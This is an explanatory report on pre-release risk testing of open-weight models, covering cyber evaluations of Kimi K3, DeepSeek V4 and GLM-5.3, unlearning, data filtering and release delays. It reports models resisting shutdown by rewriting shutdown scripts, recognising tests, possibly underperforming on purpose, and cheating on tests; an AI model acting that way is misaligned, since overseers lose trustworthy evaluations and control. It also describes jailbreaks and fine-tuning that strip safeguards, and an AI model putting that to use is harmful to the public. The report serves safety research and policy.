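Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. But the simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had made sure a route existed.

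One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. For open weights, the difference between "rarely" and "never" matters more than the average, because the user can keep trying in private, whereas the provider of a hosted service might notice the failed attempts before one succeeded. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

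Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks. The evaluators had switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed US models to measure what those models could do, but they could not do the same for a model on Moonshot's servers. Since Kimi K3 attempted the tasks anyway, refusals probably don't explain much of the gap between it and the US models. The finding also meant that the weights Moonshot planned to release would have little built-in resistance to this kind of use, so an attacker would not need to fine-tune them first.

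The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their tests, and they based their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than the estimates for other models. They did not report any fine-tuning, so the results show what Kimi K3 could do without further training, but not how much better it might become if an attacker trained it.

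The findings probably could not have influenced the release much. Four days was enough time for Moonshot to postpone publication if the model had matched the best US systems, but not to retrain it to refuse to write attacks, check that the change worked, and repeat the other tests. The assessment also includes no score that would have counted against publication. AISI planned to run its broader set of cyber tests on Kimi K3 only after the weights were public, so those results could not have informed the decision at all.

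Moonshot went ahead and published the weights, together with a technical report and some of its software for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the weights came under a custom licence. Given the scores, publishing may well have been a reasonable choice. But the timetable would have left almost as little room to respond to a worse result, unless it was bad enough to cancel the release. The assessment was probably most useful to defenders, who had a few days' notice of what anyone would soon be able to download.

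Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model was the first with open weights to equal Anthropic's strongest June model on three new simulated networks with better defences. It refused none of the tasks. Five months earlier, the most reassuring finding in the Kimi K3 assessment had been that Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models. This time, the public results also came after the weights had been released.

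### DeepSeek with and without its filters

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the source of the shutdown figures mentioned earlier, shows how much a provider's filters can affect a whole assessment. It covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but had no say in the design or the findings.

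The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help with practical laboratory problems.

The safeguards were a bigger concern than the abilities. Concordia AI used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and adapted them as it went. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding DeepSeek's guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the subject, with the largest improvement in biology. The guardrails make a hosted service safer, but if someone used a product test to decide whether to publish the weights, the results would be most misleading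 in biology, one of the areas where a mistake could do the most harm.

Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, so it ran product tests and guardrail-free tests but no adversarial fine-tuning. Its results, which place the model behind the frontier, are therefore a lower bound on what the weights can do, even though anyone could already download and retrain them. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives 13 August as the date the model appeared on Hugging Face, which was 15 weeks before Concordia AI published its report. The assessment came too late to inform that release, but it could help companies that were using the model and may have influenced DeepSeek's decision in December to test without guardrails before future releases.

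### How strong an attacker to simulate

Testers have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, which makes results difficult to interpret or compare. If testers report "no meaningful help to an attacker," the attacker could be a chemistry student working for a weekend or a funded team working in a laboratory for two years.

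Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing begins, using six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time horizon

Each attribute has several levels. Zhang compares committing to levels before testing to filing a plan before a clinical trial, which makes it harder for medical researchers to reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards. A developer that has committed to simulating a skilled team with a million dollars cannot later dismiss an alarming score by saying that few criminals have a million dollars.

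Even if mostly amateurs will misuse a model, its developer should test it with the weights altered as the strongest group likely to share its work would alter them. Novices can download the altered weights. This can justify assuming an attacker with a seven-figure budget, as OpenAI's study did, even though Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps might take only minutes and tens of dollars to remove.

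The person using the altered model may be much less capable than whoever made it. Downloading the model does not give them laboratory skills or access to a company's network. A developer could estimate what novices could do by having experts alter the model and then having novices use it to attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous task. Estimating what a state could do would require experts at both stages. A single benchmark score after fine-tuning does not distinguish between these cases. A government would probably keep its improved version to itself, so its budget is relevant to what that government might do, but much less relevant to what everyone else could download.

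Test settings can contain unstated assumptions about attackers. The institutes let Kimi K3 use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, but an attacker with more money could allow more. Some limit is unavoidable, but a developer can test at several budgets to see how much the limit matters. If ten times the money barely improves the score, as seems to have been the case with gpt-oss and hacking, a moderately richer attacker probably won't do much better. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the developer can afford, the developer has not found the worst case and should say so when reporting the result.

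Time is the hardest attribute to simulate, because testers have weeks and attackers have years. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a developer makes a material change to the training data, the later training, the model's design, its tools or how it is released. This is sensible before the weights are published. Afterwards, other people make most of the changes, and a retest can only inform decisions about the next model.

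Simulating a stronger attacker also makes it harder to get a reassuring result. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive testing. Anthropic could keep that model behind its own safeguards, but a developer planning to publish weights would have to decide whether to accept the same uncertainty permanently.

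### When a model recognises a test

Concordia AI found frequent signs that the DeepSeek model recognised certain well-known tests as tests, including one on resisting shutdown, and advises caution about those results. Testers normally assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, so this finding makes the shutdown figures less certain. They could understate resistance, because a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. They could also overstate it, because the model may respond as if the situation were a puzzle to be solved by rewriting the shutdown script.

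A model that recognises a test of its ability might also deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks, which would make it look safer than it is. Fine-tuning is a partial remedy, because training that rewards correct answers discourages holding back. It is less useful for finding out how the original model tends to behave, because the training changes that behaviour. A developer therefore needs to test both the original model, to learn how it behaves unaltered, and the fine-tuned one, to learn what a determined user could make it do.

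Models can also score too highly by cheating. Concordia AI saw some tendency for models to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. When Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser for its hacking exercises, they blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating. Testers have to redo such precautions for every test, and a more capable model may find a gap they missed.

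Reading records of a model's actions, as Concordia AI did, can reveal both problems, but only if the model leaves visible signs. Before publication, the developer can also examine the model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test, and replace familiar benchmarks with private tasks that look more like ordinary work. If a model still appears to recognise a test of dangerous ability and scores poorly, the developer should treat the result as missing rather than as evidence in favour of publication.

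## Changing the weights so that protection lasts

If tests on altered weights show that a model would be too dangerous to publish, the developer can hold it back or try to change it. Most changes a developer can make during a pause of a few weeks only suppress an ability that is still in the weights, and attackers have usually been able to restore it quickly. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model works better, at least in biology, but the developer has to do that before the staged release begins.

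### What a developer can still change

The change that requires the fewest resources is more refusal training, in which the developer shows the model dangerous requests paired with refusals. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge, so that the model can't give a useful answer even if it complies with a dangerous request. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack stops working.

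The developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model. A language model usually learns first from a large general collection of text (pretraining), then from a smaller, more carefully selected one (mid-training), and finally from example answers and scored tasks (post-training). The earlier the stage at which filtering starts, the more training the developer has to repeat. The times below are rough estimates for a large model.

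| Change | What the developer repeats | Likely time | How it has held up against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A short final round of training | Days | Very badly |
| Unlearning | A short extra round on the dangerous subject | Days to weeks | Fails within dozens or hundreds of steps |
| Tamper-resistant training | A longer round with simulated attacks | Weeks | Fails within hundreds of steps |
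| Filtered mid-training and post-training | Everything after pretraining | Months | Unknown |
| Filtered pretraining | Everything | As long as a new model | Resisted about 10,000 steps in one study |

A pause of weeks therefore leaves time for refusal training, unlearning and perhaps tamper-resistant training, along with new tests of the changed weights. Filtering the pretraining data also carries a risk that these quicker methods avoid. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter didn't work, and may then have to start again. If a developer finds during a hosted stage that its model contains too much knowledge about viruses, it can use that finding mostly for its next model.

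### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

Circuit breaking is one of the stronger unlearning methods. The developer collects harmless text and text on the dangerous subject. Training keeps the model's activations on the harmless text as they were. On the dangerous text, it pushes the new activations *b* towards being at right angles to the old activations *a*, so that *a*·*b* approaches zero. The later layers then receive numbers they can't use, and the answer becomes incoherent. A refinement called latent adversarial training disturbs the activations in ways that bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to resist these disturbances.

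In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to a model that had learned some dangerous biology, then fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia text was unrelated to biological threats and could hardly have taught the model the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that barely change. Unlearning that works by fine-tuning adds another wrapper, which further fine-tuning can remove.

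Several methods that held up in their inventors' tests have failed against other people's attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that current tamper-resistant fine-tuning can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. O'Brien and colleagues give a slightly more favorable assessment, writing that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred training steps.

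One reason is that an inventor can train against only some of the possible attacks. Tamper-resistant training tries to reduce the dangerous ability that the most effective of these simulated attacks can restore. An outsider can use the same attacks, but can also try other training data, other learning rates and other choices of which weights to change. The most effective attack available to the outsider therefore restores at least as much dangerous ability as the most effective simulated one, and in practice it has often restored much more.

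The simulated attacks are also kept short because they require so much computation. Simulating a 100-step attack at every step of training makes each step take roughly 100 times as much computation, while a real attacker runs those 100 steps only once and can easily continue. The final tests have often been small too. O'Brien and colleagues compared their fine-tuning attacks with those in ten earlier studies and found that theirs used the most distinct examples and the most steps. A claim of durability based on a much smaller attack may be accurate for that attack but of little use to a developer in predicting what will happen after the weights are published.

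A damaged model can also look safer than it is, because the damage can lower its score on a biology test even if it has kept the knowledge. Other researchers had found that TAR, a well-known tamper-resistant method, resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it required a lot of compute and was delicate to run.

Circuit breaking works well against some attacks that use only prompts, so a developer with three weeks to spare may still want to use it. But its success against those attacks does not justify publishing weights that failed a tampering test.

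### Filtering the data before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without text about a dangerous subject would be harder to tamper with. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of general web text and 50 billion tokens of more selective material. Some models were trained on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, so the researchers could measure the filter's effect directly.

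The filter had two stages. To build the first, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms and passed any document with fewer than two. About 92% of the general web text passed. In the second stage, a small classifier sorted the remaining documents into those about the dangerous subject and those that only used some of the same words. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples, some of them labelled by biology experts.

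The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. That share should fall for larger models, because training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, while filtering compute depends only on the amount of text. With the same filter and text, the share would be less than 0.1% for a model ten times as large. Filtering therefore adds little computing if the developer plans it before training, but a developer that decides on it too late has to train the model again.

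The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the general text and 9.4% of the selective material. A milder filter used the classifier to avoid discarding harmless documents from the selective material, and removed about 5% of it.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier. Always choosing the longest answer on this test scores 46%, far more than random guessing should, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team saw no loss from filtering on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

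To simulate a well-targeted attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the filter's key terms. Each step covered up to 32,768 tokens (16 × 2,048), so training on 305 million tokens took close to 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack, and withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had quickly undone the protection from circuit breaking, did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

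The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost less than $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more, and they expect data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need material that is more dangerous and probably harder to obtain. The need for this material protects a model much better against an amateur than against a government laboratory, which may already have it.

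The researchers also tried teaching the model false information about biological threats, hoping it would be harder to correct later. This did not clearly work better than filtering and often raised the model's scores on the subject, perhaps because even false documents made the model more familiar with the vocabulary.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work well against general bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. Other studies found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts, possibly because a model needs some experience of harmful requests to recognise them. A developer can filter out some of the exact facts needed for a laboratory procedure, because they appear in relatively few documents, but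 insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge. Developers therefore can't expect filtering to make a model refuse harmful requests.

The main figure, 10,000 steps, comes from the method's inventors, as did many earlier claims that did not last. They acknowledge that other attacks might work better, and one attack they tried, which altered the model's activations, was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions. Still, there is good reason to expect this protection to last longer, because an attacker has to teach the model something instead of uncovering knowledge already there. The UK AI Security Institute ranks data filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, although its researchers helped write the study.

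### When the attacker supplies the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They made 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, each of which a non-expert would find hard without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary.

Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because it interferes with how the model processes the subject wherever the information comes from:

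| Attack | Circuit breaking alone | Filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Fails quickly | Holds |
| Fine-tuning on threat-related biology | Fails early | Substantially resists about 10,000 steps |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Holds | Fails |
| Fine-tuning, then putting the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Combining the two methods protected a model against more kinds of attack than using either alone, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. Someone who has the weights can easily fine-tune the model and then prompt it this way.

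O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger when a search tool supplies the answer, because a person could use the same tool. This is convincing when one paper answers the question, but less so when a project involves combining fifty papers, spotting outdated instructions and working out why an experiment failed. A capable model could help with all of these tasks even if it had learned none of the facts in training, and their test did not measure this kind of help.

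On a hosted service, this weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. The provider could give a vaccine researcher the missing knowledge without putting it into weights that anyone might later download.

### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of filtering may matter a great deal, which could explain why it failed for gpt-oss. But developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence why the results differed.

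OpenAI may have removed less data. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works better when it covers a whole scientific field than a niche topic. If a developer removes only descriptions of weapons, the model can still learn most of the virology behind them from ordinary papers. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* would have discarded many of those papers too.

Model size may also have made a difference. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models learn more from each example, but it is unclear whether they need stricter filters as a result. They may learn a fact from a passing mention, or work it out from several harmless documents. Thinking Machines hopes to separate dangerous knowledge from general ability, but has a similar doubt, since a capable model might re-derive what the developer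 filtered out.

The two studies also measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* mostly tested whether a model could recall facts without help. OpenAI's simulated attacker trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, which would let it look up missing facts. Even in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering failed when the prompt contained the answer, so the two results may be less contradictory than they appear.

To separate these explanations, a developer would need to test two models that differ only in the filter, each with and without a browser. A research group can afford to train both at 6.9 billion parameters, but at the size of a leading model, the developer would have to pay for the most expensive part of development twice. It would be cheaper to train such pairs at several smaller sizes and see whether the filter's benefit shrinks as the models grow. Until someone does this, a developer should not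 assume that filtering keeps as much knowledge out of a large model as out of a small one.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried filtering for hacking instead of biology, on a much larger model. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot began hosting it on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights appeared on Hugging Face.

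According to Moonshot's account, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's hacking ability rose steadily as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced this ability to security-related material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the presence of those tasks. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

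The company then compared the public version with a similar one trained on the full data. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. The table below lists the scores given in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the last column converts them to tasks solved, assuming the test has 21 tasks.

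| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, to 47.7. The public model is still almost two and a half times as successful on this test as its predecessor. If there are only 21 tasks, the model lost two of them to the removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

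An attacker could also make up much of the difference by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% after three attempts would imply a 54% chance of success on each attempt, and 81% would imply 43%. At 43%, the attacker would succeed 89% of the time with four attempts and 94% with five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, so this calculation overstates how much extra attempts would help.

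Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it, though perhaps by only one task. But AISI's December results, described earlier, show that even after the removal, the release extended what people could do with open weights.

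Moonshot's test also seems easier than the one the British and American institutes used on K3. K3 never managed to run code of its choice in CAISI's assessment, but it did so in a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, where that counts as success. The 81% is not directly comparable with the scores of the US models in the institutes' assessment.

Moonshot's removal may have achieved so little because it came late. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the beginning. Another likely reason is that the remaining coding tasks taught much of the same skill. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations, because both versions started from K3.

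The case also provides little evidence about what a developer can fix during a hosted stage. Moonshot had removed the material before hosting began, and the 12 days of hosting before publication would have been far too short to repeat the post-training. K3.1 Pro came out 14 weeks after K3, which gives a rough idea of how long a round of post-training can take.

Fine-tuning a model of nearly three trillion parameters would be expensive, and Tse and colleagues expect this to limit tampering with the largest models mainly to well-funded groups. Whether the removal lasts matters less for K3.1 Pro than it would for a filtered biology model, because K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks even after the removal. Moonshot did publish a comparison with and without its safeguard, which other developers rarely do. The comparison would be more useful if Moonshot gave the number of tasks and repeated it after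 adversarial fine-tuning.

### Biology and hacking compared

Filtering is most attractive if it can remove a dangerous ability and keep a similar beneficial one. Thinking Machines suggests that this may be possible in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which reagent to use and under what conditions. A model that has not read those findings can't easily reason its way to them, and most of its users will never need them.

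Hacking depends much less on isolated facts. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code carefully, work out what the programmer assumed and think of an input that breaks the assumption. A good programmer does the same when fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an example of closely intertwined abilities, and leave open whether filtering can limit one without the other. The example of K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering can't do this to any great extent, at least when it starts after pretraining and the developer also wants an excellent coding model.

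An attacker could also replace the material removed by a filter more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. Many descriptions of software flaws and working attacks are public because defenders need them. A computer can check whether an attack on a test program succeeded, so a model can practise thousands of times without an expert to grade it. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

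Lawmakers can treat attack and defence tools differently even when both require the same skill. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. A data filter can't make this distinction, because it must keep or discard a document before anyone knows how the model's resulting knowledge will be used.

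Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But a filter that removed a model's ability to find flaws would also remove much of that benefit. To find out whether defenders lose as much as attackers, a developer would need to run the same comparison between models trained with and without the security data, testing how well they find and repair flaws.

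Filtering also separates dangerous biology from useful biology less cleanly than the unchanged general scores suggest. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college questions to test whether filtering harmed useful biology, but they left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous material. Researchers in those fields are the most likely to miss what the filter removed. They are a fairly small group, however, and a developer could serve many of them through a hosted model with access to the missing papers. A similar compromise would not work for cybersecurity, because filtering would disadvantage almost everyone who writes software.

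## What a delay before publication buys and costs

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous skill from its model can still choose when to publish it. Waiting can let the developer learn more about the model before committing to release, and let defenders use it to repair their systems before attackers get a copy that nobody supervises. A delay can bring either benefit without the other. If the developer will publish on a fixed date regardless of test results, the results don't help it decide, but defenders can still use two weeks of early access. If only the developer's own staff have the model, they may learn a great deal about it while defenders repair nothing.

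### When waiting is worth the cost

The argument for waiting to learn has four premises:

- Publication is irreversible.
- The interval will produce relevant evidence or repairs.
- The developer can still change its decision.
- The expected gain is larger than the benefits that users lose by getting the model later.

The irreversibility of publishing a model's weights does not by itself justify a delay. Publication will be just as irreversible next year, so the same argument would justify waiting forever.

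Suppose two weeks of testing has a 2% chance of revealing a problem in time for the developer to prevent a loss of 500 units. The expected benefit of testing is 0.02 × 500 = 10 units. If users lose 1 unit for each week of delay, the developer should wait, because the expected benefit exceeds the 2 units users lose. The delay would break even if the chance were 0.4%.

That 2% is the product of three probabilities. There might be a 5% chance that the model has such a problem, a 50% chance that the tests find it, and an 80% chance that the developer acts on the result (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02). If the developer has already decided to publish regardless, the 80% becomes zero and so does the value of learning, however good the tests are, but users still lose the 2 units. Moonshot came close to this with Kimi K3, because it had fixed the publication date before the outside results arrived.

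Longer delays tend to bring smaller gains. For example, if the first fortnight of testing is worth 10 units and each fortnight finds half of the problems that remain, the next three are worth 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If the drawbacks of each fortnight's delay amount to 2 units, the developer should wait six weeks but not eight. No developer knows these numbers precisely, but one that delays a release should at least be able to say what it is looking for and what it would do if it found it.

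### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters (Baptista and Chen) that, as far as Wagner knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and all of its improvement came from post-training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that both accounts could be true because Z.ai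 rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended.

The model card compares the models on three hacking tests. CyberGym mainly measures whether a model can find a flaw and confirm that it is real, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure whether it can build working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
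|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours (of 869) | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours (of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Baptista and Chen attribute the Claude scores to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards. GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym is about 11 of 1,507 tasks, which could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models at building attacks, but far ahead of both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose weights were already public.

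Z.ai gave the model first to selected security partners and said that only verified users would get its most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Later in August, before the weights were published, ordinary customers could use the hosted model through an API or a subscription costing $18 to $168 a month. For most of the public, the delay therefore mainly held back a copy without Z.ai's filters, rather than the model itself. Z.ai also published a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still withholding the full model. If Flash had learned some of the same hacking skills, those skills were already public.

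On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public register of flaws that its models had found. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the register listed 2,436 findings across 269 open-source projects on 18 August, including 1,097 findings rated high or critical. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the findings. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally means that the finder keeps the details secret while the software's maintainers prepare a fix. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and several Chinese security companies took part in this work.

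*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. The licence adds little protection. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). Z.ai had acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month.

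### What Z.ai tested and changed

At the launch, Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. Only the model's learned refusals could be released with the weights.

When the weights came out, Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability. The announcement gave no results, and the model card describes no safety tests from those two weeks and no changes that Z.ai made because of them. The card's hacking scores are the ones Z.ai had announced on 14 August. If Z.ai retrained the model between then and the release, either the retraining did not affect those scores or Z.ai did not measure them again.

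Z.ai has not shown that the delay produced any evidence, or said what result would have made it withhold the weights. It may have tested the model carefully and found good reasons to release them, but without that information, other developers can't learn from any tests it ran and outsiders can't judge whether two weeks was enough.

The public evidence about the safeguards came a month after the weights were published. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and a hosted Claude model can rely on protections that published weights cannot have. Even so, the result suggests that any refusal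 training Z.ai added was weak, and a developer could have discovered this in two weeks.

A full outside assessment would probably have taken longer. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release, although its preliminary tests of Kimi K3 with the British institute took a week. Z.ai could have had some independent results before publishing GLM-5.3 if it had given evaluators access on the first day and waited. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released, and found the model to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

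### How long repairs take

Two weeks is also short compared with the time it takes to repair software. Somebody has to check that a reported flaw is real, the maintainers have to write and release a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software since November 2025:

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
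|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a released fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. For the rest, human review is the slowest step, and the firms have confirmed thousands of flaws that nobody has yet reported. Maintainers have released fixes for only about 12% of the reported flaws. That share will probably rise, because many of the reports are recent, but people are not protected until they install the fixes.

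Even if maintainers wrote all 629 fixes after Anthropic announced its main early-access programme for defenders in April, they averaged only 20 to 25 a week. At that rate they would write at most 50 in two weeks, while Z.ai had 2,383 flaws under embargo. The comparison is rough because the two companies looked at different software, and some maintainers may have begun work on Z.ai's reports before the launch. Two weeks could have helped well-staffed projects fix a few urgent flaws, but it could have done little about most of the list.

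Publishing the weights may also shorten the useful life of an embargo. Lang (2026) argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, that "LLM-discovered vulnerabilities should be considered already publicly known", because another person who asks a similar question should expect a similar answer. This slightly overstates the case, since a model may need many attempts to find the same flaw twice. But anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 on 28 August could run it on the same 269 projects and expect to find some of the same flaws without seeing Z.ai's list. A developer that uses its model to find thousands of flaws and then publishes it before most of them are fixed gives attackers a good way to rediscover them.

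### Early access without publication

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The company expected other developers to match this ability soon, so it gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

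Z.ai's launch used similar language, and Wagner described it as a kind of "Project Glasswing" that treats openness as an asset. Z.ai also announced Open Source Shield, under which it would audit selected open-source projects and give people access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic had no plan to publish Mythos, so its defenders' head start would last until somebody else's model caught up. Z.ai's partners, however, would lose their advantage on a date that Z.ai had chosen and could have postponed.

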